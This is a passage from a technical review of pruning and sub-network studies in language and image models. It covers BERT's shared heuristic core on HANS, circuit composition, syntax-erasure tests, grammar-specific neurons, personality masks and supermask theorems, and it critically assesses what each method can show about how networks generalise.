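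A model needs word-matching heads even for sentences on which word matching alone gives the wrong answer. To determine that "The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor", a model can first match "doctor" and "president" across the two sentences and then compare their roles. The overlap heuristic uses only the matching, but heads that compare roles depend on it too. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that BERT first learns a core of simple features and then generalises by adding heads that build on them.

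They also say that the three heads together matter more than the sum of their separate effects. This is true of the swap, where accuracy fell by 83.1 points against a sum of 75.8, and narrowly true of the preposition case, but not of the other two. On the "if" case, for example, the combined drop was 12.9 points and the sum was 21.1. A combined drop larger than the sum mainly suggests that the heads can partly stand in for one another. The drop in HANS accuracy itself is better evidence that other heads depend on the core.

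This evidence comes mostly from heads in layers 2 to 4. Removing head 11 of layer 8 slightly raised accuracy on all four HANS cases, and removing head 10 of layer 10 raised it by 8 points on the "if" case. We would expect both effects if these heads favour the shortcut. The core may therefore combine early heads that supply features for both kinds of answer with later heads that make "entailment" more likely.

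The name "heuristic core" also fits the three early heads less well than it seems to. Without them, the model wrongly answered "entailment" to about 96% of the swapped pairs, so it still behaved as if it were following the overlap heuristic. Perhaps other heads also detect overlap, or the average outputs that replaced the three heads pushed the model towards that answer. Either way, the full model needs these heads more for generalising than for following the heuristic, so removing them would make it less robust.

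The table doesn't identify which later heads use the core's output. A more direct test is to change what an early part of the model attends to and see whether a later part's attention changes too. Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first attention layer of their sorting models to attend to a chosen number, and the second layer then usually attended most to a number between the current one and the chosen one. Raising the chosen number also raised the number the second layer attended to most, up to a point. They interpret this as the first layer giving the second an upper limit for its search. A similar experiment on BERT could show which heads use the matches between words.

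Other networks seem to replace a shortcut instead of building on it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) studied small transformers whose training data contained a shortcut strongly correlated with the right answer. All of them developed a shortcut circuit early, and a different circuit later displaced it in those that generalised. Switching off attention in a model that was still using the shortcut raised its accuracy by 42 percentage points on inputs designed to defeat the shortcut. Removing the early core heads from BERT had the opposite effect.

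### Shared or disjoint?

Both studies found sub-networks within one model that agree on familiar data and differ on unfamiliar data, and Ahuja and colleagues called the BERT result "in line with" their own. They described the two sub-networks in their question-formation model as competing, but sub-networks that push towards different answers can still share many of their heads, as those in BERT do.

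The studies also differ in ways that could explain why their results look so different:

| | Question formation | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | Random weights | Pretrained on ordinary text |
| Training data | Both rules fit every example | A few hundred examples contradict the shortcut |
| Pruning loss rewards | Right or wrong answers | Agreement with the full model |
| A removed head contributes | Zero | Its average output |
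| Comparison of sub-networks | By their scores | By their scores and the heads they share |

Pretraining alone could favour a shared core. If BERT already has heads that match repeated words, fine-tuning can use them for the shortcut and then add to them. A network trained from random weights starts without such heads, and it might develop two solutions side by side.

The pruning losses also differ. Gen-prune and Train\Gen-prune each reward an extreme, whereas the loss in the BERT study did not favour sub-networks that generalise perfectly or ones that never generalise. The study's failure to find two such sub-networks is therefore not strong evidence that BERT lacks them.

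The overlap between sub-networks depends on what replaces a removed head's output. Under zero ablation, two sub-networks might share heads only because both depend on the background values those heads supply. This can't explain why the nine BERT heads are always kept, because Bhaskar and colleagues used mean ablation, which preserves those values. If the hierarchical and linear sub-networks shared heads, this explanation would still be possible, and repeating the searches with mean ablation would test it.

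Researchers could easily make the missing measurement by running Gen-prune and Train\Gen-prune with a dozen seeds each, listing the heads that survive every run of both, and removing those heads from the full model. If the model could then no longer follow either rule, the two sub-networks would depend on a shared set of heads. Researchers could also run the equivalent of Gen-prune on BERT, using a few HANS pairs from each case and testing on the rest.

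*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions about the model, disjoint circuits can exist for the same task, so two sub-networks with no heads in common could be two copies of one solution. Overlap is also inconclusive by itself, because two different solutions may share general-purpose heads. The case for a common base in BERT is fairly strong because it doesn't depend on overlap alone. Removing the shared early heads damages the behaviour that supposedly competes with them.

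### RoBERTa, GPT-2 and larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiments on RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. RoBERTa generalised far better than BERT, scoring 99.4% on the subject–object swap and 83.1% on the "if" case. At 50% sparsity, its 12 sub-networks scored between 84.1% and 85.8% on MNLI, but between 46.0% and 87.0% on the swap. Eleven heads appeared in all 12 and in the sub-networks from before the model generalised. The effective size again rose with generalisation.

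Removing individual core heads did less damage than in BERT. The largest drop came from removing head 11 of layer 6, which cut the preposition case from 93.2% to 73.9%. This supports the same account, but also suggests that RoBERTa depends less on any single head.

GPT-2 generalised so poorly that Bhaskar and colleagues used only the "if" case, on which the full model scored 47.4%. Its sub-networks again varied widely, but the sparser ones did better, averaging 33.9% at 60% sparsity and 26.9% at 40%. The sparser sub-networks did worse on two types of pair where the correct answer was entailment. Answering "entailment" less often would produce both changes without any better understanding of "if".

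Twelve heads appeared in all of GPT-2's sub-networks. Removing some of them raised accuracy on the "if" case by up to 10 points, while removing others lowered it by up to 13. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has learned shortcuts for contradiction as well as for entailment. GPT-2 seems to have a shared core, as BERT does, but the account of BERT in which the core holds entailment shortcuts and other heads add generalisation does not seem to apply.

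All three models are small, with about 110 to 125 million weights. Bhaskar and colleagues urge caution in applying their results to models with 7 billion weights or more, which might generalise in a different way.

Later work on larger models has found related patterns, mostly in arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for sums written as symbols, code or word problems. The highest-ranked neurons formed a small core shared by all three formats, while lower-ranked ones were increasingly specific to one. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that overlap between the circuits for two formats correlates with generalisation from one to the other. But the second paper measures only which units the formats engage and does not explain why the relationship holds.

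*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identified heads in Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion weights, that help to link a word such as "who" to the place in the sentence where it belongs. Multiplying these heads' outputs by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. This is consistent with syntactic heads helping a model to resist the overlap shortcut, but the gain is small and the model stays close to chance.

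## Sub-networks for parts of a task, and claims about larger models

In BERT, some early heads match repeated words, and the model seems to use those matches in later steps. A network that works in steps might carry out each step in a separate part. To test this with pruning, an experimenter can build a task from known steps, search for a sub-network that does one step, and check what the rest of the network can still do.

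### A task made of two subroutines

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. Each image contains two shapes. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could either check separately whether one shape is inside the other and whether the shapes touch, and combine the answers, or compare each image with a single template for "inside and touching".

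Lepori and colleagues call each check a subroutine, and say that a network has structural compositionality to the extent that it computes the subroutines in separate parts. You can't tell this from accuracy on the task, because a network with separate checks and a network with a single template could both score 100%.

They trained each network on the full task, froze its weights, and trained a mask over the individual weights to find a sub-network that does only one of the checks. For the "inside" check, three images had one shape inside the other and the fourth did not, and whether the shapes touched did not affect the correct answer. They then tested this sub-network on two sets of examples from the full task. The odd image fails only the "inside" check in the first set and only the "touching" check in the second. A sub-network that computes only "inside" should do well on the first set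 and perform at chance (25%) on the second.

Next, they removed the sub-network from the full model, keeping only the weights that the mask had switched off. If the two checks are in separate parts of the network, the remaining model should fail on the "inside" examples but still solve the "touching" ones. If the network uses a single template, accuracy should fall by about the same amount on both.

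The removal test is the more informative of the two, because the loss used in the search does not depend on what the leftover weights can do. The search does reward a sub-network for detecting "inside" and ignoring "touching", so finding one that does this is not very surprising. However, Lepori and colleagues did use the leftover weights to choose between searches. For each network and subroutine, they tried 24 settings and kept the one that produced the sub-network whose removal best separated the two sets on validation examples. Their results therefore describe the cleanest separation they found, which may not be typical.

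Each of their gates equals sigmoid(βs), where the optimiser trains s and β grows during training until it reaches 200. Unlike the gates of Louizos and colleagues, these are not random. Early on, when β is 1, an s of 0.05 gives a gate of about 0.51, so the gate can still move either way. When β reaches 200, the same s gives 0.99995 and an s of −0.05 gives 0.00005, so the gates have become on/off choices.

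### Results by architecture, and the effect of pretraining

Lepori and colleagues built three image tasks, each combining two checks from "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes. They also built two odd-one-out tasks from sentences. In the first, three sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, and the fourth has a plural subject or a plural verb, as in "the senator to the side of the parents are young". One subroutine checks whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other checks the verb. The second task does the same for reflexive pronouns such as "herself" and "themselves".

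The table counts the subroutines for which each test gave a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

| Network | Subroutines | Sub-network better at its own subroutine | Removal affected the two subroutines differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (image network) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Wide ResNet50 (image network) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| BERT-Small (four-layer transformer) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The sub-networks passed the easier test every time, but the removal test gave a clear result for only half of the subroutines. Each image result comes from only three trained networks, so the tests could have missed real differences. Lepori and colleagues also tried a vision transformer but left it out because it never exceeded 86% on any of the image tasks. The evidence on transformers therefore comes from one small language model.

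How clearly the sub-networks separated also varied within a task. In ResNet50s trained on touching and number, removing the "touching" sub-network mostly preserved performance on the number check, but removing the "number" sub-network did not clearly preserve performance on the touching check. Lepori and colleagues suggest that these networks detect touching in a small separate part and count shapes more diffusely. For "inside" and "touching", neither removal gave a clear separation in ResNet50, and the pattern did not differ significantly from that in an untrained network.

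Even a clean separation doesn't show how a sub-network performs its part of the task. In the language tasks, the subject is always the second word of the sentence, so a sub-network could check the number of that word without identifying it as the subject. This resembles the first-noun shortcut in tense reinflection. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge the problem but say it doesn't affect their question, which is whether the network does the two checks in separate places.

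When BERT-Small started from weights pretrained on ordinary text, removing the sub-network for one subroutine was more likely to preserve the other, and results varied less between random seeds. A model trained to predict English words has probably already learned to track singular and plural forms, and fine-tuning can reuse that ability. ResNet50 showed no clear benefit from pretraining on unlabelled images from the same tasks. The language comparison is incomplete because two of the three pretrained models failed to learn the singular version of the pronoun task.

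### Does a generalising sub-network use syntax?

A network can have the right parts and still lack compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. Kumon and Yanaka trained transformers to translate sentences in which phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects. A mask trained on some of the sentences with new combinations greatly improved the models' translations of the rest. They ran the same experiment on semantic parsing, in which the model turns a sentence into a logical formula for its meaning.

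The masks covered single weights, and the improvement was smallest for phrases that modified subjects in semantic parsing:

| Task | Position of the phrase | Full model | Sub-network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Indirect object | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Translation | Subject | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Semantic parsing | Indirect object | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Semantic parsing | Subject | 0.1% | 12.4% |

To test whether these sub-networks relied on syntax, Kumon and Yanaka erased syntactic information from the sub-networks' internal vectors and measured accuracy again. The erasure method, LEACE, changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can use them to predict a chosen set of labels. They applied it to every layer in turn. One set of labels marked where phrases begin and end, and another marked grammatical relations between words, such as which noun is the object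 of a verb.

With indirect objects, erasing information about either phrase boundaries or grammatical relations made the full model much worse. Erasing all the phrase boundaries cut the sub-network's accuracy almost to zero in both tasks. Erasing all the grammatical relations had the same effect in semantic parsing but not in translation. The sub-network therefore relies on syntax.

But the sub-network doesn't rely on syntax alone. In "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", a purely structural solution has to represent "in the room" as part of the phrase about the girl. Kumon and Yanaka therefore erased only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, and expected a compositional solution to fail completely. The sub-network got worse, but by much less than when they erased all the phrase boundaries. They take this as evidence of a second, non-syntactic solution, which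 seems to matter more in translation than in parsing.

This conclusion depends on the erasure having worked. In a check on the encoder's last layer, a linear classifier could almost never recover all the labels in a sentence afterwards, with a highest rate of 9.7% of sentences after all grammatical relations were erased. Word-by-word translation from the sub-network's vectors fell only from 87.9% to 83.8% after phrase boundaries were erased, so general damage did not cause the collapse in accuracy. Some information could survive in a form that a linear classifier can't detect, but that would make it hard to explain why accuracy fell almost to zero.

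In sentences where the phrase modified a subject, erasing information about phrases that modify direct objects raised the sub-network's accuracy, especially in semantic parsing. These phrases had modified only direct objects in training, and the sub-network seems to have associated them too strongly with that position. Removing information can therefore improve generalisation, as switching off attention heads did in question formation.

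Kumon and Yanaka also repeated the searches at different points in training. In translation, accuracy after erasure was mostly stable from 200 of the 500 passes through the data onwards, while the unerased sub-network kept improving. They infer that the model learned the non-syntactic solution early and the syntactic one gradually. Adding training sentences in which a relative clause modified the indirect object raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Most of that gain disappeared when they erased information about phrases on indirect objects, so the extra examples seem to have made the model rely more on structure.

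### Combining circuits for string operations

Overlap between sub-networks is easier to interpret when the experimenter knows how the tasks are related. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million weights on ten operations that edit strings of symbols. Each input names the operation to perform. Given A B C D, for example, "echo" produces A B C D D, "repeat" produces A B C D A B C D, "swap" produces D B C A, and "shift" produces B C D A.

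For each operation, they searched for a sub-network, which they call a circuit, that agreed with the full model. They used mean ablation and the same kind of non-random gates as Lepori and colleagues, with each gate controlling one number in the output of an attention or feed-forward step. Five searches for the "prepend" circuit, with different random seeds, produced identical masks, whereas the searches in BERT had kept different heads each time.

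The circuits were specific to their operations. When the input specified a swap, the copy circuit largely kept copying. At positions where the two operations produce different symbols, its agreement with the full model was only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The copy circuit was the smallest and could not repeat, but the other circuits contained most of it, so the repeat circuit could copy with 90% accuracy.

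To measure overlap, Mondorf and colleagues divided the number of parts in both circuits by the number in at least one of them. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and pairs among the circuits for reverse, swap and shift scored between 0.36 and 0.42. Two random masks that each kept 20% of the parts would score about 0.11. But several of these circuits keep much of the decoder's attention to the input and very little of its feed-forward steps, so two of them would overlap by more than 0.11 even if their parts were chosen at random within each type.

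Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every part that was in either one. Some combinations could do operations that neither circuit could do well alone:

| Circuit | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Repeat | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Swap and repeat combined | 13% | 0% | 56% | 84% | 31% |

When combined, the repeat and reverse circuits scored 78% on "echo", which neither could do alone. Mondorf and colleagues see this as a sign that the network is modular to some degree.

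The combined circuit may work on "echo" because it happens to include enough of the parts that "echo" needs. The full model can already do "echo" almost perfectly, and the combined circuit is a larger piece of that model than either circuit alone. The gain isn't evidence that the model builds "echo" out of "repeat" and "reverse", because repeating A B C D and then reversing the result gives D C B A D C B A, which is nothing like an echo. Adding the same number of random parts to the repeat circuit would show how much of the gain comes from size alone.

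The table also shows that the repeat circuit scores 86% on its own operation but, surprisingly, 0% once the swap circuit is added, even though none of its parts are missing. The added parts may interfere, or the cause may be the averages that replace the removed parts. These averages came from swap examples for the combined circuit, but from repeat examples for the repeat circuit alone. Mondorf and colleagues also found that mean and zero ablation led to noticeably different circuits for the same operation, so a search that returns the same mask every time has not necessarily found the only circuit.

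### Hierarchical and linear grammars in large language models

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, looked for separate mechanisms in six open models from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. They ranked neurons by their importance for each grammar, compared the lists, and removed the highest-ranked neurons from the full model. They did not search for a sub-network that could do the task alone.

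They wrote 18 grammars, three hierarchical and three linear in each of English, Italian and Japanese. The hierarchical grammars are ordinary sentence patterns, such as "a woman reads a chapter" or its passive form. The linear grammars use the same words but follow rules based on word position. One English grammar inserts "doesn't" as the fifth word ("a woman reads a doesn't chapter"), and another reverses the order of all the words. Each prompt contained ten sentences labelled as following or breaking a grammar's rule, and the model had to label an eleventh, a task on which random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

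The table averages the accuracies of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues over the three grammars of each kind, for three of the models.

| Model | English, hierarchical | English, linear | Italian, hierarchical | Italian, linear | Japanese, hierarchical | Japanese, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 97% | 68% | 83% | 61% | 92% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 93% | 66% | 79% | 63% | 89% | 81% |
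| Qwen 2, 0.5 billion weights | 68% | 63% | 60% | 57% | 57% | 55% |

Across all six models, the hierarchical advantage was significant in English and Italian but not in Japanese. This advantage doesn't have to come from separate mechanisms. As Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out, judging sentences by a linear grammar is an unusual task on unusual text, so it could be harder even for a model that used one mechanism for everything. The contrast also differs from the one in question formation, where both rules fit the same training data, because here only the hierarchical sentences are familiar.

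To rank the neurons, they paired each sentence with a version that has the opposite answer, such as "a woman reads a chapter" and "a woman reads chapter a". A neuron here is one number in the output of an attention or feed-forward step. Its importance is an estimate of how much the answer would change if the neuron took its value from the other sentence:

estimated effect = slope × (value on the other sentence − value on this sentence)

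The slope measures how quickly the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers changes as the neuron's value changes. This estimate, called attribution patching, takes much less compute than replacing neurons one at a time. For each grammar, the top 1% of neurons were kept.

Pairs of hierarchical grammars shared significantly more of these neurons than pairs of one hierarchical and one linear grammar did (p < 0.001). Linear grammars shared few of them with each other, and their combined lists contained about twice as many distinct neurons as those of the hierarchical grammars. So the models don't appear to have a single mechanism for linear grammars. This is unsurprising, since reversing a sentence has little in common with inserting a word.

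The hierarchical grammars may share neurons for a simpler reason than phrase structure. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made the ungrammatical sentences for these grammars by swapping the last two words. In the English examples, this always puts an article such as "a" or "the" at the end, where no grammatical sentence has one. A neuron that responds to a misplaced article would help with all three grammars, and a model could get every answer right from the last word alone.

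They then replaced the outputs of the chosen neurons with their averages. If the mechanisms are separate, removing the hierarchical neurons should do more damage on hierarchical grammars than removing the same number of linear neurons, and the opposite should hold on linear grammars. The table gives the p-values for the difference between the two removals.

| Grammars tested | English | Italian | Japanese |
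|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Linear | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

Only the first prediction held. Removing the hierarchical neurons hurt judgements on hierarchical grammars significantly more than removing the linear neurons did, but on linear grammars the two removals did not differ significantly in any language. In English and Japanese, removing the hierarchical neurons also hurt linear judgements more than removing random neurons did. The paper's title calls the mechanisms disjoint, but these results support the weaker claim that some neurons matter especially for hierarchical grammars and that many of them also help with linear ones.

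Many of the models scored not far above 50% on the English and Italian linear grammars, so their accuracy had little room to fall, which may have hidden part of the effect. In English and Italian, both sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral and the larger Qwen model showed the expected pattern for both kinds of neurons, but Llama 2 and the smallest Qwen model did not. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues suggest that specialisation may increase with scale.

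They also tested whether the hierarchical neurons respond only to familiar words. They replaced the content words with invented ones, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle", and removed the neurons they had identified using real English. As before, removing the hierarchical neurons did more damage on hierarchical sentences than removing the linear ones (p = 0.004), but the difference on linear sentences was not significant (p = 0.41). The neurons therefore respond to more than familiar nouns and verbs. But the invented sentences in their examples keep "a" and "the", so this test doesn't rule out neurons that respond to misplaced articles.

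### Personality sub-networks in Llama-3-8B

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. They built masks that change how large language models answer personality questionnaires, and they say the resulting sub-networks reveal "genuine internal computation paths".

Their method needs no optimiser. They run a small set of texts typical of a personality type through the model and give each weight a score:

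score = size of the weight × average size of its input on those texts

For each neuron, they keep the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 40%, and set the rest to zero. A variant also accounts for how much each input varies. The personality types come from the Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which has four scales: introverted or extraverted (I/E), sensing or intuitive (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and perceiving or judging (P/J). Ye and colleagues note that the questionnaire is not a validated psychological test.

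A weight gets a high score if it is large and its input is active on those texts, whether or not it contributes to a personality. Most such weights are probably active on other texts too. In Llama-2-13B, the masks for opposite traits differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average, so the "introvert" and "extravert" sub-networks share almost all their weights.

Ye and colleagues also have a contrastive version of the method, which assigns competing weights to one trait or its opposite. This reduced the overlap between the masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking from 0.40 to 0.18, on the same measure that Mondorf and colleagues used. The procedure itself separates the masks, so their separation is not evidence about how the model was organised beforehand.

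With the best settings, the masks switched the model to a chosen personality type in 75% of attempts. On a two-way test of power-seeking answers, the best mask for Llama-3-8B scored 60.5%, compared with 45.5% for prompting and 69.5% for fine-tuning.

The claim about computation paths relies on a further test. Llama-3-8B normally answers as an ENFJ, and with a mask for the opposite I/E and P/J traits it answers as an INFP. Ye and colleagues restored the missing weights in one component at a time, leaving the rest of the mask in place, and counted the answers on each scale:

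| Weights restored | Introverted/extraverted | Sensing/intuitive | Thinking/feeling | Perceiving/judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the whole INFP mask applies) | 12/2 | 4/16 | 3/17 | 15/4 |
| Part of the attention step in layer 0 | 11/3 | 5/15 | 3/17 | 17/2 |
| Part of the feed-forward step in layer 3 | 9/5 | 8/12 | 9/11 | 6/13 |
| Part of the feed-forward step in layer 25 | 10/4 | 5/15 | 4/16 | 9/10 |

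Restoring part of layer 3 changed the P/J result from 15/4 to 6/13, a large move back towards the original type. Ye and colleagues conclude that this layer contains a causally necessary part of the INFP sub-network.

The test shows that the INFP answers depend on the absence of certain weights. It restores the weights the mask had removed and leaves every weight in the sub-network in place. The result is therefore evidence about the weights that pruning removed, and doesn't identify a path through those that remain. It also doesn't show that the unpruned model uses this sub-network when it writes in the style of an INFP.

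The changes also weren't limited to the scales on which the two types differ. ENFJ and INFP share the letters N and F, yet restoring part of layer 3 moved the answers towards S and T. This may be because the unmasked model had weaker preferences on those scales, but the comparison doesn't include its scores. The questionnaire has at most 20 answers per scale, and Ye and colleagues used a single random seed, so the smaller changes could easily be noise.

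A mask that shifts questionnaire answers is one of several ways to steer a model's personality. *DPN-LE* (Zheng et al., 2026) steers the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B by changing the activity of only 0.5% of its neurons, without removing most of its weights. Building masks of the same sparsity from neutral text, and restoring the same components, would show how much of the change in Llama-3-8B is related to personality.

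## What pruning can find in a network that never learned the task

Searching for a mask is a form of training that differs from ordinary training only in adjusting gates instead of weights. It uses the same kind of optimiser and loss, and it learns from labelled examples. When Gen-prune returns a sub-network that always picks the main clause's auxiliary, a sceptic can therefore say that the model learned the hierarchical rule only during the search.

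Experiments on image classifiers in 2019 showed that a mask can give an ability to an untrained network, so the objection can't be dismissed on the grounds that masks only expose abilities learned in training.

### Supermasks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across this in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) while studying a way to shrink networks. In the lottery-ticket procedure, a researcher trains a network, removes its smallest weights, resets the remaining weights to the random values they had before training, and trains again. The smaller network often learns as well as the full one. To test whether holding the removed weights at zero matters, Zhou and colleagues froze them at their initial random values instead. This worked significantly worse, except at high levels of pruning.

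Their explanation is that a weight that ends up small has usually been shrinking during training. Setting it to zero moves it further in the same direction, so applying the mask has some of the same effect as training. To measure this effect, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, noted which weights became small, and removed those weights from the untrained version. The remaining weights kept their random initial values, yet accuracy rose from the chance rate of 10% to nearly 40%. They called a mask that raises an untrained network's accuracy above chance a supermask.

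That mask still carried information from a trained network. Zhou and colleagues then froze the random weights and trained only the mask, with one on/off probability per weight. The table gives accuracy on new images of handwritten digits and new images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The second column shows results for an improved rule, which keeps weights that became large without changing sign.

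| Network | Random weights, mask taken from training | Random weights, learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Photographs, 2 convolutional layers | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Photographs, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

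Rescaling multiplies the surviving weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones. If half the weights in a layer are gone, the rest double. With rescaling, the network with six convolutional layers came within two points of its trained version. The masks for the networks with four and six convolutional layers also overfitted, as trained weights do, so Zhou and colleagues had to stop the search early.

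Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the random draws were limiting the method's performance, because a large network almost never draws the same sub-network twice. They gave each weight a score, kept a fixed share of the weights in each layer by choosing those with the highest scores, and trained only the scores. On CIFAR-10, sub-networks of sufficiently wide and deep random networks were as accurate as the same networks with trained weights. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, they found a sub-network of a random Wide ResNet-50 that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its accuracy.

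The random network's weights contained no information about photographs, so the sub-network's ability to recognise them came entirely from the choice of which weights to keep. Testing on new images doesn't reveal this, because these masks generalise to them. If a sub-network found by masking single weights does a task well, that isn't by itself evidence that the original network had learned anything about the task.

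### Why a large random network contains almost any other

Ramanujan and colleagues give a simple argument for why good sub-networks should exist. Let q be the tiny probability that one particular sub-network has weights close enough to those of a good trained network, and let S be the number of sub-networks. The probability that none of them is close enough is roughly

(1 − q)^S

If q is one in a trillion and S is 281 trillion, the formula gives about e⁻²⁸¹, which is effectively zero. Widening the random network makes S grow extremely fast. The formula treats the sub-networks as independent, though they share most of their weights, so it illustrates the idea without proving it.

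The proofs came soon afterwards, and they build the target network one connection at a time. Suppose the target has a connection of strength 0.38, and the random network has five two-step paths between the corresponding points. The strength of each path is the product of its two random weights. If the strengths are 0.82, −0.61, 0.45, −0.29 and 0.14, keeping the first four paths and removing the last gives a total of 0.37, an error of 0.01.

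Five paths allow 32 different sums, and each extra path doubles that number, so roughly three or four more paths are enough to get another decimal place right. The random network therefore doesn't have to be enormous, because its width grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

Pensia and colleagues made this precise in a theorem published in 2020. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) restates it for a target matrix that turns m numbers into m′ numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random network with one hidden layer contains a sub-network that approximates the matrix to within an error of ε, provided the hidden layer has on the order of m log(mm′/min(ε, δ)) neurons.

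### The theorem for transformers

Wen and colleagues extend the result to transformers. Their Theorem 3 starts with any target transformer in which no weight matrix can make a vector longer, and a larger transformer with every weight drawn at random between −1 and 1. The sizes must be as follows, where N is the number of positions in the input:

| | Target | Random transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | L | 4L |
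| Length of the vector at each position | m | O(m log(Lm/δ)) |
| Length of the vectors that attention compares | mₐ | O(mₐ L log(mₐmLN/(εδ))) |
| Feed-forward step | 2 layers of width w | 4 layers of width O(max(m, w) L log(wmLN/(εδ))) |

By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the random transformer has a set of individual weights that can be set to zero to make it approximate the target on every input whose vectors have length at most 1. The two outputs then differ at every position by at most ε times the length of the longest input vector.

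Wen and colleagues don't work out the constant factors that the notation O(…) leaves out, so the theorem doesn't determine how wide the random transformer must be in practice. A six-layer target needs 24 random layers. The theorem also simplifies the problem by leaving out the final step that turns vectors into words and by allowing the mask to switch off layer normalisation, which rescales each vector and is hard for later layers to undo.

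The proof uses two layers of the random transformer to imitate each layer of the target:

- Attention compares positions by means of two matrices multiplied together. This has the same form as the two-step paths, so pruning both random matrices can bring their product close to the target's.
- A third matrix, the value matrix, determines what information attention passes on. Wen and colleagues prune it down to a small invertible block, then prune the layer before it to supply inputs that this block turns into the right values.
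- The target's feed-forward step consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Two random layers imitate each matrix, which is why the random step has four layers.

Each layer can magnify an error in its input by a factor on the order of L², so small errors grow as they pass through the network. Wen and colleagues allow for this growth by requiring the error in each piece to shrink exponentially with the number of layers. The width depends only on the logarithm of that error, which is why the last two rows of the table have a factor of L.

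This takes 2L layers. The other 2L are pruned so that they pass their input on almost unchanged. These pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network, and Wen and colleagues draw a conclusion about interpretability from this.

For any weight matrix in the random transformer and any two targets that meet the theorem's conditions, the transformer can, with high probability, be pruned to approximate either target with that matrix identical in both pruned versions. This is possible because the matrix's layer can be a pass-through layer in both. If one target forms questions by the hierarchical rule and the other by the linear rule, a researcher who examined only that matrix could not tell which rule the pruned network follows.

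The result shows that such pairs of networks exist, but not that training tends to produce them. The matrices that perform the computation may also differ plainly between the two versions, so someone who examined every matrix might well tell the networks apart. Wen and colleagues accept that readable components can emerge in trained models. They warn against drawing conclusions from one component in isolation, and they support this warning with separate results on bracket matching, including a proof that a transformer can do the task with uniform attention.

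The theorem implies that a large enough random transformer contains a hierarchical sub-network, a linear one, and approximations of a great many other models. Saying that a large model "contains a sub-network" for some rule is therefore almost uninformative if the sub-network can be any subset of the weights. The important question is whether the mask had to supply the rule or only select it, and the answer depends heavily on the number of gates.

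### How much 48 gates can add

A mask over attention heads controls whether each head contributes but can't change how it works. In the question-formation models, Gen-prune searches among 2⁴⁸ sub-networks for one that gives the right answer to 100 sentences, each with four possible auxiliaries. There are 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, possible lists of answers, so specifying the right one takes 200 bits, while the mask holds 48.

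Suppose that every sub-network guessed each answer at random. The probability that a given one gets all 100 right is 2⁻²⁰⁰, and the expected number of perfect sub-networks is

2⁴⁸ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁵²

This is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so we can ignore a lucky perfect fit. The result holds even if sub-networks that share heads make similar guesses, because expected numbers add whether or not the guesses are independent.

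A partial fit is more likely. If the 281 trillion sub-networks' answers were independent guesses, the best sub-network would get about 62 of the 100 sentences right. It would score only about 25% on new sentences, whereas the sub-network that Gen-prune found scored 100% on the full set of 10,000.

The same calculation gives a different result for Train\Gen-prune, which looks for wrong answers. A random guess is wrong three times out of four, so 100 wrong answers contain only about 42 bits, fewer than the mask can hold. Among 281 trillion random guessers, about 90 would get all 100 sentences wrong. The 100 sentences alone would be poor evidence of a linear sub-network. The evidence against luck is that the sub-network also scored 100% on familiar sentences and 0% on the full generalisation set.

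But the sub-networks of a trained model don't answer at random. Suppose a model has several heads that together favour the main clause's auxiliary, and one strong head that favours the first auxiliary. Closing the strong head's gate could then change the model's answers from linear to hierarchical on every sentence. Specifying one gate out of 48 takes fewer than 6 bits, so very little information can completely change a model's behaviour when both rules are already present.

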